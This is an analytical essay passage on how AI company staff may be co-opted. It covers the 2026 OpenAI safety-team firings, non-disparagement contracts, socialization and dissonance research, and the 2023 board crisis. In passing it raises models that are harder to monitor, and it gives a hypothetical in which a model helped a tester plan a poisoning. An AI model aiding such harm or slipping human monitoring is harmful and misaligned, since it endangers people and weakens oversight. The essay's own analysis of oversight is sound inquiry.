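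Korbak, Balesni and Wang each described a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article critical of OpenAI. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email.

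On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. They said OpenAI was writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation because it had never had to run one like it. Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had checked with his managers. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, but the IT department failed to do so. She then accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and reported it within minutes. The three also denied leaking information to a news site about a model that would be harder to monitor.

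OpenAI gave a different account the next day, saying an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not connect the decision to METR or Hugging Face.

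Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. The researchers have an interest in describing their conduct as normal, and the company has an interest in describing its decision as routine. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have told METR more than a written rule allowed, in a job he could hardly have done while following that rule strictly. The main disagreement is whether the policies were "clear", and OpenAI could help settle it by publishing the rules it says the researchers broke. Its duty to protect former staff's privacy might explain why it hasn't described their conduct, but not why it has been vague about the rules.

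The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who know only that three people lost their jobs after an investigation into sensitive information, and not exactly which rule they broke, will probably avoid outside evaluators altogether instead of just following that rule. The letter's report that former colleagues had become afraid is anecdotal. It also noted that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, so many staff had been willing to disagree in public before October. Fewer signatures on the next comparable petition would be better evidence that staff had become afraid to speak.

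OpenAI continued to work with outside evaluators, announcing on 16 November that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's earlier promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

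This is a narrow way for employees with doubts to reach an outsider, because they must first identify themselves to their employer. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Still, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that address much of this problem. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

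### What silence hides from outsiders

OpenAI's old exit agreement had no such provision, and a calculation shows how much difference that makes. Suppose that 100 people have left a company, that 40 of them have serious criticisms, and that half of all critics will speak publicly if no contract prevents it. If 90% of the leavers, and of the critics among them, have signed a non-disparagement agreement and obey it, then 4 critics are free to speak and 2 of them do. An outsider can estimate the number of critics as

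critics = speakers ÷ (share free to speak × share of free critics who speak)

Suppose two critics speak publicly, and half of the critics who are free to speak do so. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreements will assume that everyone is free to speak and estimate 2 ÷ (1 × 0.5) = 4 critics. An outsider who knows that 90% signed will estimate 2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 40, which is correct. The ban on mentioning the agreement therefore does further harm by hiding the number needed to correct the estimate. Even the better estimate is rough, since one more speaker would raise it by 20.

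Non-disparagement agreements also bias the public record, because they let former employees praise the company but don't let them voice old worries that return after they leave. Outsiders who look for co-optation by checking whether people's views change back after leaving will therefore underestimate how common it is. Confidentiality can make co-optation look more common than it is, because outsiders may assume that staff who can't show their evidence were co-opted.

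The 2024 changes offer a partial test of how much the contracts mattered. If the contracts were the main cause of silence, criticism should have increased after OpenAI gave up its clauses. In June 2024, current and former staff of frontier companies did publish an open letter, reproduced by VentureBeat, calling for a "right to warn" the public. But the scandal had also drawn attention to the subject, and Shlegeris found that many people who leave stay quiet even without a contract.

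### What confidentiality protects

Some secrets do need keeping. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers produced by its training, could run the model without the company's safeguards. Details of how to get a model to help with a biological weapon are similarly dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote a memo arguing that the company was protecting its weights and research secrets too weakly against foreign spies. He shared it with the board after a major security incident and, by his account, relayed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. The board was entitled to know about the company's security, so punishing him for telling it would not have kept any secret from a spy.

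Leaks can also harm safety work. Korbak and colleagues, who denied being the source of the news article, wrote that it had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to models that are hard to monitor. Companies are more willing to discuss such limits with rivals if they trust that what they reveal will stay private. Staff may also speak more frankly in internal debates about a release if they don't expect their words to appear in the press.

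These reasons justify protecting particular facts, but they give little support to a ban on criticism. A former employee who says that a company's safety plan is inadequate tells a spy nothing useful, and defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods. Listeners can't check the opinion without the facts behind it, but they can ask the company to show those facts to an evaluator who is free to publish a conclusion.

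## Team loyalty and learning the organisation's views

Contracts limit what insiders can tell outsiders, but most of an insider's conversations are with colleagues. In the exchange about Carlsmith's shares, the Anthropic employee who played down equity listed other pressures they did feel, including their social circle, a secure, high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of being among the few who know what is going on. All of these can change an insider's mind without anyone intending it.

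### How newcomers learn an organisation's views

Socialization is how newcomers learn an organisation's norms and come to share them. It starts before the first day, when candidates preparing for interviews read the company's account of itself and practise explaining why they agree with it. During induction they learn which projects matter. They pick up the rest, including which questions sound naive, from a few colleagues they trust.

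Safety-minded employees also learn the company's vocabulary. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted to create a "race to the top on safety", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and makes its rivals compete on safety. An employee who doubts that competing makes AI safer has to explain why, while colleagues who believe it need only repeat the phrase. In 2023 OpenAI listed "AGI focus" first among its core values and declared anything that did not help build safe, beneficial AGI out of scope. Safety research could fit within that scope, but asking whether anyone should build AGI at all would fall outside it.

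Promotion reinforces these lessons. Managers promote people whose judgement they trust, and they easily trust judgement that resembles their own.

In *Toward a Theory of Organizational Socialization* (1979), John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein described six choices that organisations make about newcomers. An organisation can train newcomers together or alone, and apart from regular staff or among them. It can set a fixed order of steps, a fixed timetable, both or neither. It can give them an experienced guide or leave them to work out the job themselves. It can affirm the identity they arrived with or try to strip it away, as military training does.

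Van Maanen and Schein thought the way an organisation trains newcomers affects whether they accept a job as they find it (a "custodial" response) or try to change its purpose. They expected a custodial response when newcomers follow set steps on an uncertain timetable, learn from an experienced guide and lose some of their old identity. They expected newcomers to be more likely to redefine the job when they learn alone and informally, without a guide, and their employer values them as they are.

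Most safety-minded insiders hope to redefine the job. On Van Maanen and Schein's theory, the first safety researcher at a small company has a good chance of doing so, since nobody held the post before and the company probably hired them for their opinions. The fortieth has less chance, because they join a department with mentors, a review process and an accepted idea of what safety work is. If the theory is right, growth alone would make a company's safety staff more conventional.

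In a 2007 meta-analysis, Alan Saks, Krista Uggerslev and Neil Fassina found that newcomers who went through more structured socialization were clearer about their role, more committed to the organisation, less inclined to quit and more likely to take a custodial view of the job. Guidance from experienced colleagues and affirmation of the newcomer were most strongly linked to how well people settled in. This complicates the original theory because it suggests that a warm welcome can bind people to an organisation as well as harsh treatment does.

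These are correlations, and they come largely from newcomers' own descriptions, so people who liked the job may have remembered a better welcome. The studies measured commitment and attitudes to the job. An employee can be devoted to a company and still think its next product is dangerous, so the meta-analysis is much stronger evidence that socialization creates loyalty than that it changes beliefs about risk.

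### How an organisation becomes uniform without persuading anyone

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider offered a rival explanation for why colleagues think alike. In his model, people apply to organisations that suit them (attraction), organisations hire applicants who fit (selection), and those who don't fit leave (attrition). The staff grow more alike over time even if nobody changes their mind. Schneider thought this was dangerous for the organisation, because people who resemble one another are slow to notice changes in the world around them.

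In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues tested part of the model on the personality scores of about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations, and found that managers in the same organisation had similar personalities. But the study measured the managers only once, so it can't show whether they were already alike when they joined.

Jennifer Chatman (1991) followed 171 new auditors at eight of the largest US accounting firms, comparing their values with their firm's when they joined and about a year later. Auditors whose values matched at the start settled in faster and stayed longer, as Schneider would expect. But those who had the most intensive socialization, such as mentoring and firm social events, also ended up closer to the firm's values.

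Both also seem likely at AI companies. Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, and several former employees told Nolan that the seven left mainly because they believed OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Their departure alone would have made the average OpenAI employee less worried about safety. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Many were also effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

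Anthropic has since grown to more than 5,000 people. Three former employees and two others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A newcomer's views depend partly on whom they have lunch with, so a change in who works at a company also changes what its staff learn from one another. An insider who joined for the company's culture may therefore absorb a different one.

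### The effectiveness trap

Insiders who keep their views may still stop expressing them. James C. Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House, left government in 1966 over the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he explained how capable, well-meaning officials had produced a disastrous policy partly through "the effectiveness trap", in which officials with doubts kept quiet, or gave way on the issue in front of them, to preserve their influence on later ones. Even senior officials with money and secure reputations did this because they feared losing their access to power. Resigning would have ended whatever small chance they had of preventing something worse.

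Officials who did object could still be ignored, because colleagues who can predict an objection can allow for it in advance and stop listening. George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, opposed escalation, and his colleagues encouraged him to act as the official devil's advocate. Thomson thought this made everybody feel better, since Ball had spoken for what he believed and the others had heard the case against the war, but the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

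The reasoning behind the trap is easier to judge with some numbers. Suppose that objecting uses up all of an insider's influence, so that they can do it only once. Let p be the chance that an objection succeeds today and b the good it would do. Let p′ and b′ be the same quantities for a later decision, and q the chance that the insider will really speak up when the later decision comes. Waiting is better only if

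q × p′ × b′ > p × b

Suppose an objection has a 10% chance of preventing a harm of 100 units today, and would have a 30% chance after a promotion. Objecting now is worth 10 units. Waiting is worth 30 only if the insider is certain to speak up later. If the chance of that is one in four, waiting is worth 7.5, and they should object now.

After the promotion, the same calculation is likely to favour waiting again, because another promotion is possible. Someone who always waits for greater influence has a q of zero, so their silence achieves nothing however senior they become. Each decision to wait seems sensible to the insider because they assume they will not wait the next time.

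An insider's chance of success can't rise for ever, so a careful planner would eventually stop waiting. Stopping is harder in AI because each generation of models is more capable than the last, so the next release always seems more important than the current one, and b′ in the formula keeps growing.

Waiting to object is sometimes right. An employee who knows that the company will decide next spring whether to let its models run without human review, and who will be in the room, has a good reason not to fight over the wording of a blog post this autumn. The case for waiting is much weaker if they can't name the later decision. They should also check whether objecting would harm their position. A well-argued objection can add to someone's influence, especially if they turn out to be right, and colleagues may take a long silence for agreement and plan accordingly.

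Thomson saw these officials at work, but he could not know what they would have achieved by speaking out. Some may have stayed silent because they had fewer doubts than he thought.

### The staff revolt at OpenAI

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff publicly took a side in a dispute over the company's leadership, giving outsiders an unusual view of what loyalty to a company involves. The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission of making sure AGI benefits humanity. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, supported the decision.

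By Monday morning, about 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The total soon passed 700, and Sutskever was among those who signed. By early Wednesday, Altman had agreed to return with a mostly new board.

OpenAI never published a breakdown of the signatures by team. Kokotajlo later estimated that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of AGI. Up to 70 employees did not sign, so anywhere from none to all of those 30 could have signed. Some leading safety researchers wanted the board to resign, including Jan Leike, who publicly called for it to do so. He and Sutskever ran the team working on how to control AI smarter than people.

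The staff may have signed for several reasons, the most charitable being that they honestly disagreed with the board. The signatories wrote that the board was incapable of overseeing the company and had given no written evidence for its allegations despite many requests. People who had worked with Altman for years, and heard no specific charge against him, could reasonably conclude that the board was wrong. According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by outside lawyers, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. The board had not warned the staff about a dangerous model, so they were not ignoring such a warning when they signed.

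Staff also had a financial reason to sign. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. In the earlier example of an employee who argues for a delay, one person's opinion hardly affected the share price, but here the staff were acting together, and their threat could determine whether the company survived. Microsoft's chief technology officer promised to match their pay, which reduced the risk of signing but did not guarantee the value of their shares.

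Peer pressure is harder to measure. Signatures are public, so each colleague who signs makes a missing name more noticeable. The rapid rise from 500 signatures to more than 700 fits this explanation, but some people may have needed a few hours to read the letter. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some employees felt pressure to sign and did not want to work at Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that staff believed the only alternative to his return was the company's collapse, and that many were afraid to oppose him. Toner had an obvious interest in explaining events this way, although employees of any company could plausibly fear a returning chief executive.

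Loyalty to colleagues would have swayed many people even without any of this. It seems to have mattered to Sutskever, who wrote on the Monday that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never intended to harm OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the wife of Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had resigned in support of Altman, had pleaded with Sutskever to change his mind. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding.

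In a 2025 legal deposition, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had compiled a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for other directors. He reversed his position in three days. The timing makes this look like social pressure, but he had also learned that the staff felt strongly about the dismissal, which he had not expected. He may have thought as badly of Altman as before but decided that removing him was not worth destroying the company.

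One passage in the letter suggests co-optation more strongly than the number of signatures does. As proof that the board was unfit, the signatories said it had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But a mission to benefit humanity could in principle require the end of a particular company, and OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with another project under some conditions. Many staff apparently found it hard to separate the mission from the company, though they may also have thought that the board was using a good principle to excuse a badly handled decision.

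### Hiring for mission and making room for dissent

Companies that hire for their mission attract people who may leave if the company seems to have abandoned it. Anthropic's application form has asked candidates why they want to work there and told them that the company values the answer highly. Recruits who take the question seriously arrive with a standard for judging the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

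Shared purpose can also make staff too willing to trust their leaders. In an online debate about Anthropic's record, one outsider said the company had probably given its staff a sensible explanation for each controversial decision. Employees who hear these explanations one at a time may accept them all, while outsiders notice that the decisions mostly point in the same direction. An Anthropic employee replied that coordinated deception was extremely implausible in a company with so many people who had left OpenAI in protest. The employee thought it more likely that well-meaning leaders sometimes held biased beliefs, or reported events selectively without feeling they were deceiving anyone.

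This reply is convincing about conspiracy, but socialization is well described as selective reporting by sincere people. Former OpenAI staff would quickly spot a lie, but they are not obviously better than anyone else at noticing which facts a friendly, honest manager left out.

Anthropic tolerates public disagreement. It hired Carlsmith knowing that he saw a serious chance that the company would help cause human extinction. He also expected to worry much more than its typical employee about losing control of AI, and he published both opinions as he joined. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's safety culture was relatively strong but still inadequate.

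But an organisation can welcome dissent without acting on it, as Ball's colleagues did. Wong (2026), in *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, described a company that warns loudly about AI's dangers and "can't quite bring itself to slow down". To find out whether dissent matters, an observer would need a list of internal objections and their outcomes, including how many delayed a release or changed a policy. Counting employees who feel free to speak would not be enough, since people in the effectiveness trap may feel free to speak but plan to do it later.

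### Why surveys of staff can't settle the question

In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed its employees and a sample of US adults about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reported that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff also thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

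The 91% could reflect groupthink or the judgement of people who know the technology best. It could also reflect selection, since people who expect little from AI rarely apply to Anthropic. A single survey can't show how many staff already held this view when they applied.

Sacher and colleagues favour the explanation that staff have different experience of AI. They found that 59% of staff, but only 26% of adults who use AI at work, said AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, so the groups reasoned alike in that respect. But staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can already do. If staff simply knew the present technology better, the groups should have disagreed about that too. They disagreed mainly about how fast AI will progress, and on that staff may have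 private evidence, a shared belief or both.

The two samples also differ, as 박정환 (2026) describes in a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The company polled its own staff and received 1,334 responses, probably from about a quarter of the workforce, which it did not weight. The 10,980 members of the public came from an online panel and could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers. When the polling firm repeated the survey with other adults in September, the public's figure had risen from 39% to 44%. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the public is slower to reach views that staff already hold.

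A more basic problem for the study of co-optation is that the survey did not cover whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. It covered what AI will be able to do, how people will use it and how it will affect jobs. An employee who expects Nobel-level AI by 2030 may be more frightened than the average citizen.

Like Anthropic's staff, AI experts in general view AI differently from the public. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Wiblin, who interviews researchers for 80,000 Hours, that Pew's surveys found these experts far more optimistic about AI than the public. One company's culture can't explain a difference across a whole field, though the field's own culture might.

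Organisations that evaluate AI companies have their own characteristic views. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had increased the value of their work, and its staff gave the lowest answers of any group it studied. METR suspected this was because they remembered its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Their low answers could reflect learning, since the finding was about exactly this mistake. But METR may also attract sceptics, or its staff may have learned that a high estimate would sound careless to colleagues.

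Only a study that follows the same people over time can separate these explanations, as Chatman's study of auditors did. Anthropic already collects some of the necessary data. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff when they joined and how much they had used AI a year earlier. Neither study measured how opinions about risk changed, and no published study seems to have done so at any frontier AI company.

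Such a study would be fairly cheap. A company could ask recruits about the risks of AI before their first day, repeat the questions every six months, and keep asking people after they leave. An outside researcher would have to hold the answers, because few employees would tell their employer that they had grown more afraid of its products. The study would also need a comparison group, and the best one might be people who turned down an offer. At the start, they would have been about as interested in AI and as attractive to the company as those who accepted, so if the two groups' views later diverged, selection would be a much less likely explanation.

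## Commitment and self-justification

People who accept a job at an AI company also have a decision to justify, unlike those who turn one down. A researcher who works every day at a company they think endangers the world can ease the tension by resigning, by getting the company to change, or by deciding that it is less dangerous than they thought. Changing their mind is often the easiest of these, and it can happen without the influence of shares, a contract or a persuasive colleague.

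### Cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their conduct. The classic test is Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). (James Carlsmith is not the philosopher of that surname who joined Anthropic.) The two psychologists gave 71 male Stanford students an hour of very dull work. Each student spent half an hour filling a tray with spools, emptying it and filling it again, then half an hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time.

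The experimenter then told some students that his usual assistant hadn't turned up. He offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, a woman who secretly worked for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. A control group got no offer. Afterwards an interviewer, who did not know which group a student belonged to, asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The students who had lied for $1 gave an average rating of +1.35, compared with −0.05 for those who had lied for $20 and −0.45 for the control group.

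Festinger and Carlsmith explained this by treating dissonance as something that rises with

D ÷ (D + C)

where D is the weight of the beliefs that clash with what a person did, and C is the weight of the reasons for doing it. If D is 6, a weak reason worth 2 gives 0.75 and a strong one worth 18 gives 0.25. Twenty dollars was a good reason to lie, so those students could go on thinking that the tasks were boring. The others had no such excuse, and apparently decided that they had enjoyed themselves.

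Oddly, the formula implies that someone who openly joined an AI company for several million dollars can keep believing the company is dangerous, because the money is reason enough to be there. It also implies that someone who took a pay cut to join for the mission has more need to believe in it. In the experiments on financial interest, by contrast, money biased people's judgement. Both effects could occur in the same person.

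The experiment had only 20 students in each group after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of 11. Some of those 11 had refused the money or told the woman the truth, so the analysis left out a few of the people who were hardest to persuade.

### What the replication found

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of pay. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion and reminded only some that they were free to refuse. In theory, those who felt free should change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves they were forced to write it.

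*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most of the laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees, which nearly all of them opposed. One group was told that writing was voluntary, and the other was simply told to write. A third group, also told that writing was voluntary, suggested other topics for the university to look into.

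Students who were reminded that they could decline felt much freer to do so, but the reminder made no difference to their opinions. On a nine-point scale, support for higher fees rose by 1.00 points among those who had a free choice and by 0.97 among those who did not. It also rose by 0.47 in the third group, which did not argue against its own view. Arguing against one's own view therefore added about half a point, whether or not the writer felt free. The study that Vaidis and colleagues used as their model had reported a very large effect of choice, with only ten people in each group.

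Defenders of the older result replied that the students without a reminder had still felt moderately free. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that, among those who wrote for higher fees, the students who felt freer changed their opinions more. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that students with strong opinions might both feel less free and be harder to persuade, which would produce the same pattern. They also pointed to nine earlier studies that had been reported as support for the theory although people in the low-choice group had felt even freer.

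The half-point shift has more than one possible explanation. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict, as the theory predicts. But those who felt worst changed their views least, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by spending a few minutes thinking only of reasons for one side. An employee who drafts the company's defence of a release does the same thing for much longer. Which explanation is right matters little for co-optation, since in neither case do people change their minds because of better evidence about the danger.

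Other parts of the theory have held up better. When people choose between two things they like about equally, they tend to rate the chosen one higher afterwards. Some of this change is an illusion, because they probably slightly preferred that option all along. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies with 2,191 participants that corrected for this, and still found that choosing shifted preferences by 0.40 standard deviations. Someone who picks one of two similar job offers may well come to see a wider gap between the employers than they saw before choosing.

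In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a teaching chapter that Vaidis helped write, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues conclude that the replication does not refute the theory but shows that better methods are needed. They list research on people who care about animals but eat meat among the more promising lines of work. Those people resemble a worried person building AI more closely than a student writing about fees does.

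There is some evidence that people bring their opinions into line with their conduct, but the effects in careful studies are modest, and the claim that free choice is essential has lost its best evidence. The replication did not test payments, so the $1 and $20 result still rests on data from 60 students.

### Escalation of commitment

Self-justification can also affect what people do next. In *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a struggling company. Half chose whether the consumer or industrial products division would receive $10 million for development. The other half learned that a previous executive had made this choice. Each student then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two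 divisions.

In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen which company division to fund, and had seen it fail, gave it about $13 million in the next round, while students who had inherited a failing choice gave it about $9 million. Staw concluded that people put more into a losing course when they are responsible for it, a pattern known as escalation of commitment, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake.

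Some of the extra money may instead reflect an honest belief that the division would recover. The students who made the first choice had picked the division they thought better, while many of those who inherited a choice would have picked the other one. Later experiments found that people escalate more when they preferred the original option, and that those responsible for a project interpret information about it more favorably.

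Staw's experiment has a poor replication record. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), ran it with 365 Polish speakers, who simply gave more money to the more promising division. Unlike Staw, the researchers did not ask participants who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page, part of an online record of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose plans were registered in advance, found partial support.

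The omitted written justification may matter for AI companies, which produce many such documents. A researcher who signs a report explaining why a model is safe enough has justified a decision in writing, as Staw's students did and the Polish participants did not. But nobody has shown that this omission explains the failure to replicate.

Evidence is stronger for the broader sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already invested in it. It appears clearly across 98 measured effects, though its size depends on the kind of decision and many of the experiments used imaginary scenarios. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for one that was better in every respect. Swapping was free, yet 23% kept the worse ticket. People's general tendency to overvalue what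 they own explained only about a third of this.

### When carrying on is reasonable

Staying in a disappointing job is not always escalation of commitment. Past effort doesn't justify staying, but it often produces things that do, such as knowledge of the company's systems and colleagues who will listen. A researcher who has spent three years earning the trust of the people who approve releases would lose that trust by leaving.

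Waiting can also have option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. Suppose a researcher has proposed a safety rule and will learn in a year whether the company adopts it. If it does (a 30% chance), staying would do 10 units of good. If it does not, staying would do 5 units of harm by lending the company credibility. Deciding today to stay whatever happens is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so leaving is better.

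Waiting for the answer changes the sum. If the extra year does 1 unit of harm, and r is the chance that the researcher really would leave after a refusal, waiting is worth

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × (1 − r) × 5 − 1

In this example, a researcher who is certain to leave after a refusal gains 2 units by waiting. One with a 25% chance of leaving loses about 0.6 units and should leave now. Waiting is worthwhile only if r, the chance of leaving after a refusal, is above about 43%. Self-justification makes waiting worse by lowering r, because after another year of work the researcher has more to justify and finds a refusal easier to excuse.

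Staw's comparison suggests that an insider could ask whether someone who took over the post today, with the same knowledge and contacts but no part in the earlier decisions, would stay. If not, the insider's reasons for staying probably have more to do with those decisions than with the future.

### Moral disengagement

People can also carry on without changing their opinion of the danger if they come to feel that they are not responsible for it. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), by the psychologist Albert Bandura, describes eight ways in which people avoid blaming themselves for conduct that breaks their own standards, several of which fit technical work well.

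Insiders can justify their part in a decision by shifting responsibility to somebody with more authority. The engineer who runs a safety test can say that managers decide on the release, while the managers say that the safety team cleared it. Responsibility can also be shared among so many people that nobody feels it. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, people chose the strength of electric shocks that they believed another group would receive. They chose stronger shocks when they thought the victims would get the average of three people's choices than when they thought their own choice would determine the shock. People who sign off on a release may likewise feel less responsible when it needs twenty signatures.

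Softened language can be another sign of self-justification. A report might record "concerning outputs under adversarial elicitation" when the model had in fact helped a tester plan a poisoning. Technical terms are often more exact than ordinary words, so using them proves little. A better test is whether the author can put the finding in plain English and still stand by the report's conclusion.

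Bandura's list also includes playing down the consequences, which is easy when the harm is uncertain and in the future, and comparing one's conduct with something worse. For AI companies, the comparison is usually with a rival.

A study of American prison staff by Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) found the most moral disengagement among those who carried out executions and much less among those who supported the families. This fits the theory, but prisons may have chosen executioners who already felt comfortable with the work.

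Bandura's theory of moral disengagement is weak when applied to AI because it assumes the conduct is wrong. Bandura would count "I am doing this to protect people" as disengagement when it excuses harm, but a safety researcher who says it may be right. A critic who already believes the work is harmful can find disengagement in almost any defence of it, so the theory can't settle whether safety-minded people should work inside these organizations.

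### Predictions for safety researchers

These theories suggest that safety researchers at AI companies will move their red lines once a model reaches them, that their doubts will shrink after they defend their employer in public, and that the doubts will return after they leave. No published study seems to have tested any of these predictions on AI staff. Few surveys or interview studies of such staff exist from 2025 and 2026, and Anthropic's survey did not include a question about where they would draw the line.

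A red line is something a person has said they would not accept, such as releasing a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Refusing to approve a new model is awkward for people who approved a slightly weaker one, because it raises the question of why the last release was acceptable. Most of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project to beat Germany to the bomb kept working on it after Germany's defeat, and AI companies have loosened some of their published commitments. Neither case shows whether any individual's private standards changed.

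To test whether staff loosen their red lines to justify themselves, a researcher could ask them to write down several lines and compare how far each one moves. If staff have just become more relaxed about AI, all the lines should loosen. If they are justifying themselves, the lines that models have already crossed should loosen more than the others. The test is imperfect because people also learn most about whether a line was in the right place when a model crosses it.

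The closest evidence for the second prediction is the half-point shift among the students who wrote about fees. They wrote for only a few minutes and were measured immediately afterwards, so the result is weak evidence about an employee who defends the same company for years. Companies also tend to choose spokespeople who already agree with them, so finding that spokespeople have fewer doubts would not show that the role changed their minds unless someone had also asked them before they took it on. The same pressure could protect an insider who goes on record early. Joe Carlsmith published his fears about Anthropic as he joined, so he would have to contradict himself in public to drop them.

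The third prediction is the weakest. Leaving ends the social pressure, but a former employee still has a reason to think that their years of work did no harm. Someone who gave up a fortune to resign may want to justify the sacrifice, and so come to see the company as more dangerous than it is. People who resign over safety also had their doubts before they left, so their criticism isn't evidence that doubts return after leaving. The most useful people to ask would be those who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's new job, and never signed a non-disparagement agreement.

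## The belief that rivals would be worse

Many people at AI companies believe that if they stopped, a less careful company or China would build the most powerful AI instead. Bandura describes comparing one's conduct with something worse as a way people escape blame, but the comparison can also be correct. Competitive framing means judging decisions mainly by whether they keep one's own side ahead of a rival. It can change what insiders do without making them less afraid, because a researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone can treat that as a reason to hurry.

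### The case for staying at the frontier

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, so a careful company can make its rivals' models safer as well as its own. Such a company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and detailed risk reports that help the public oversee the industry. Its good practices also attract talented people, which pushes competitors to adopt the same practices. Anthropic's staff call this a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

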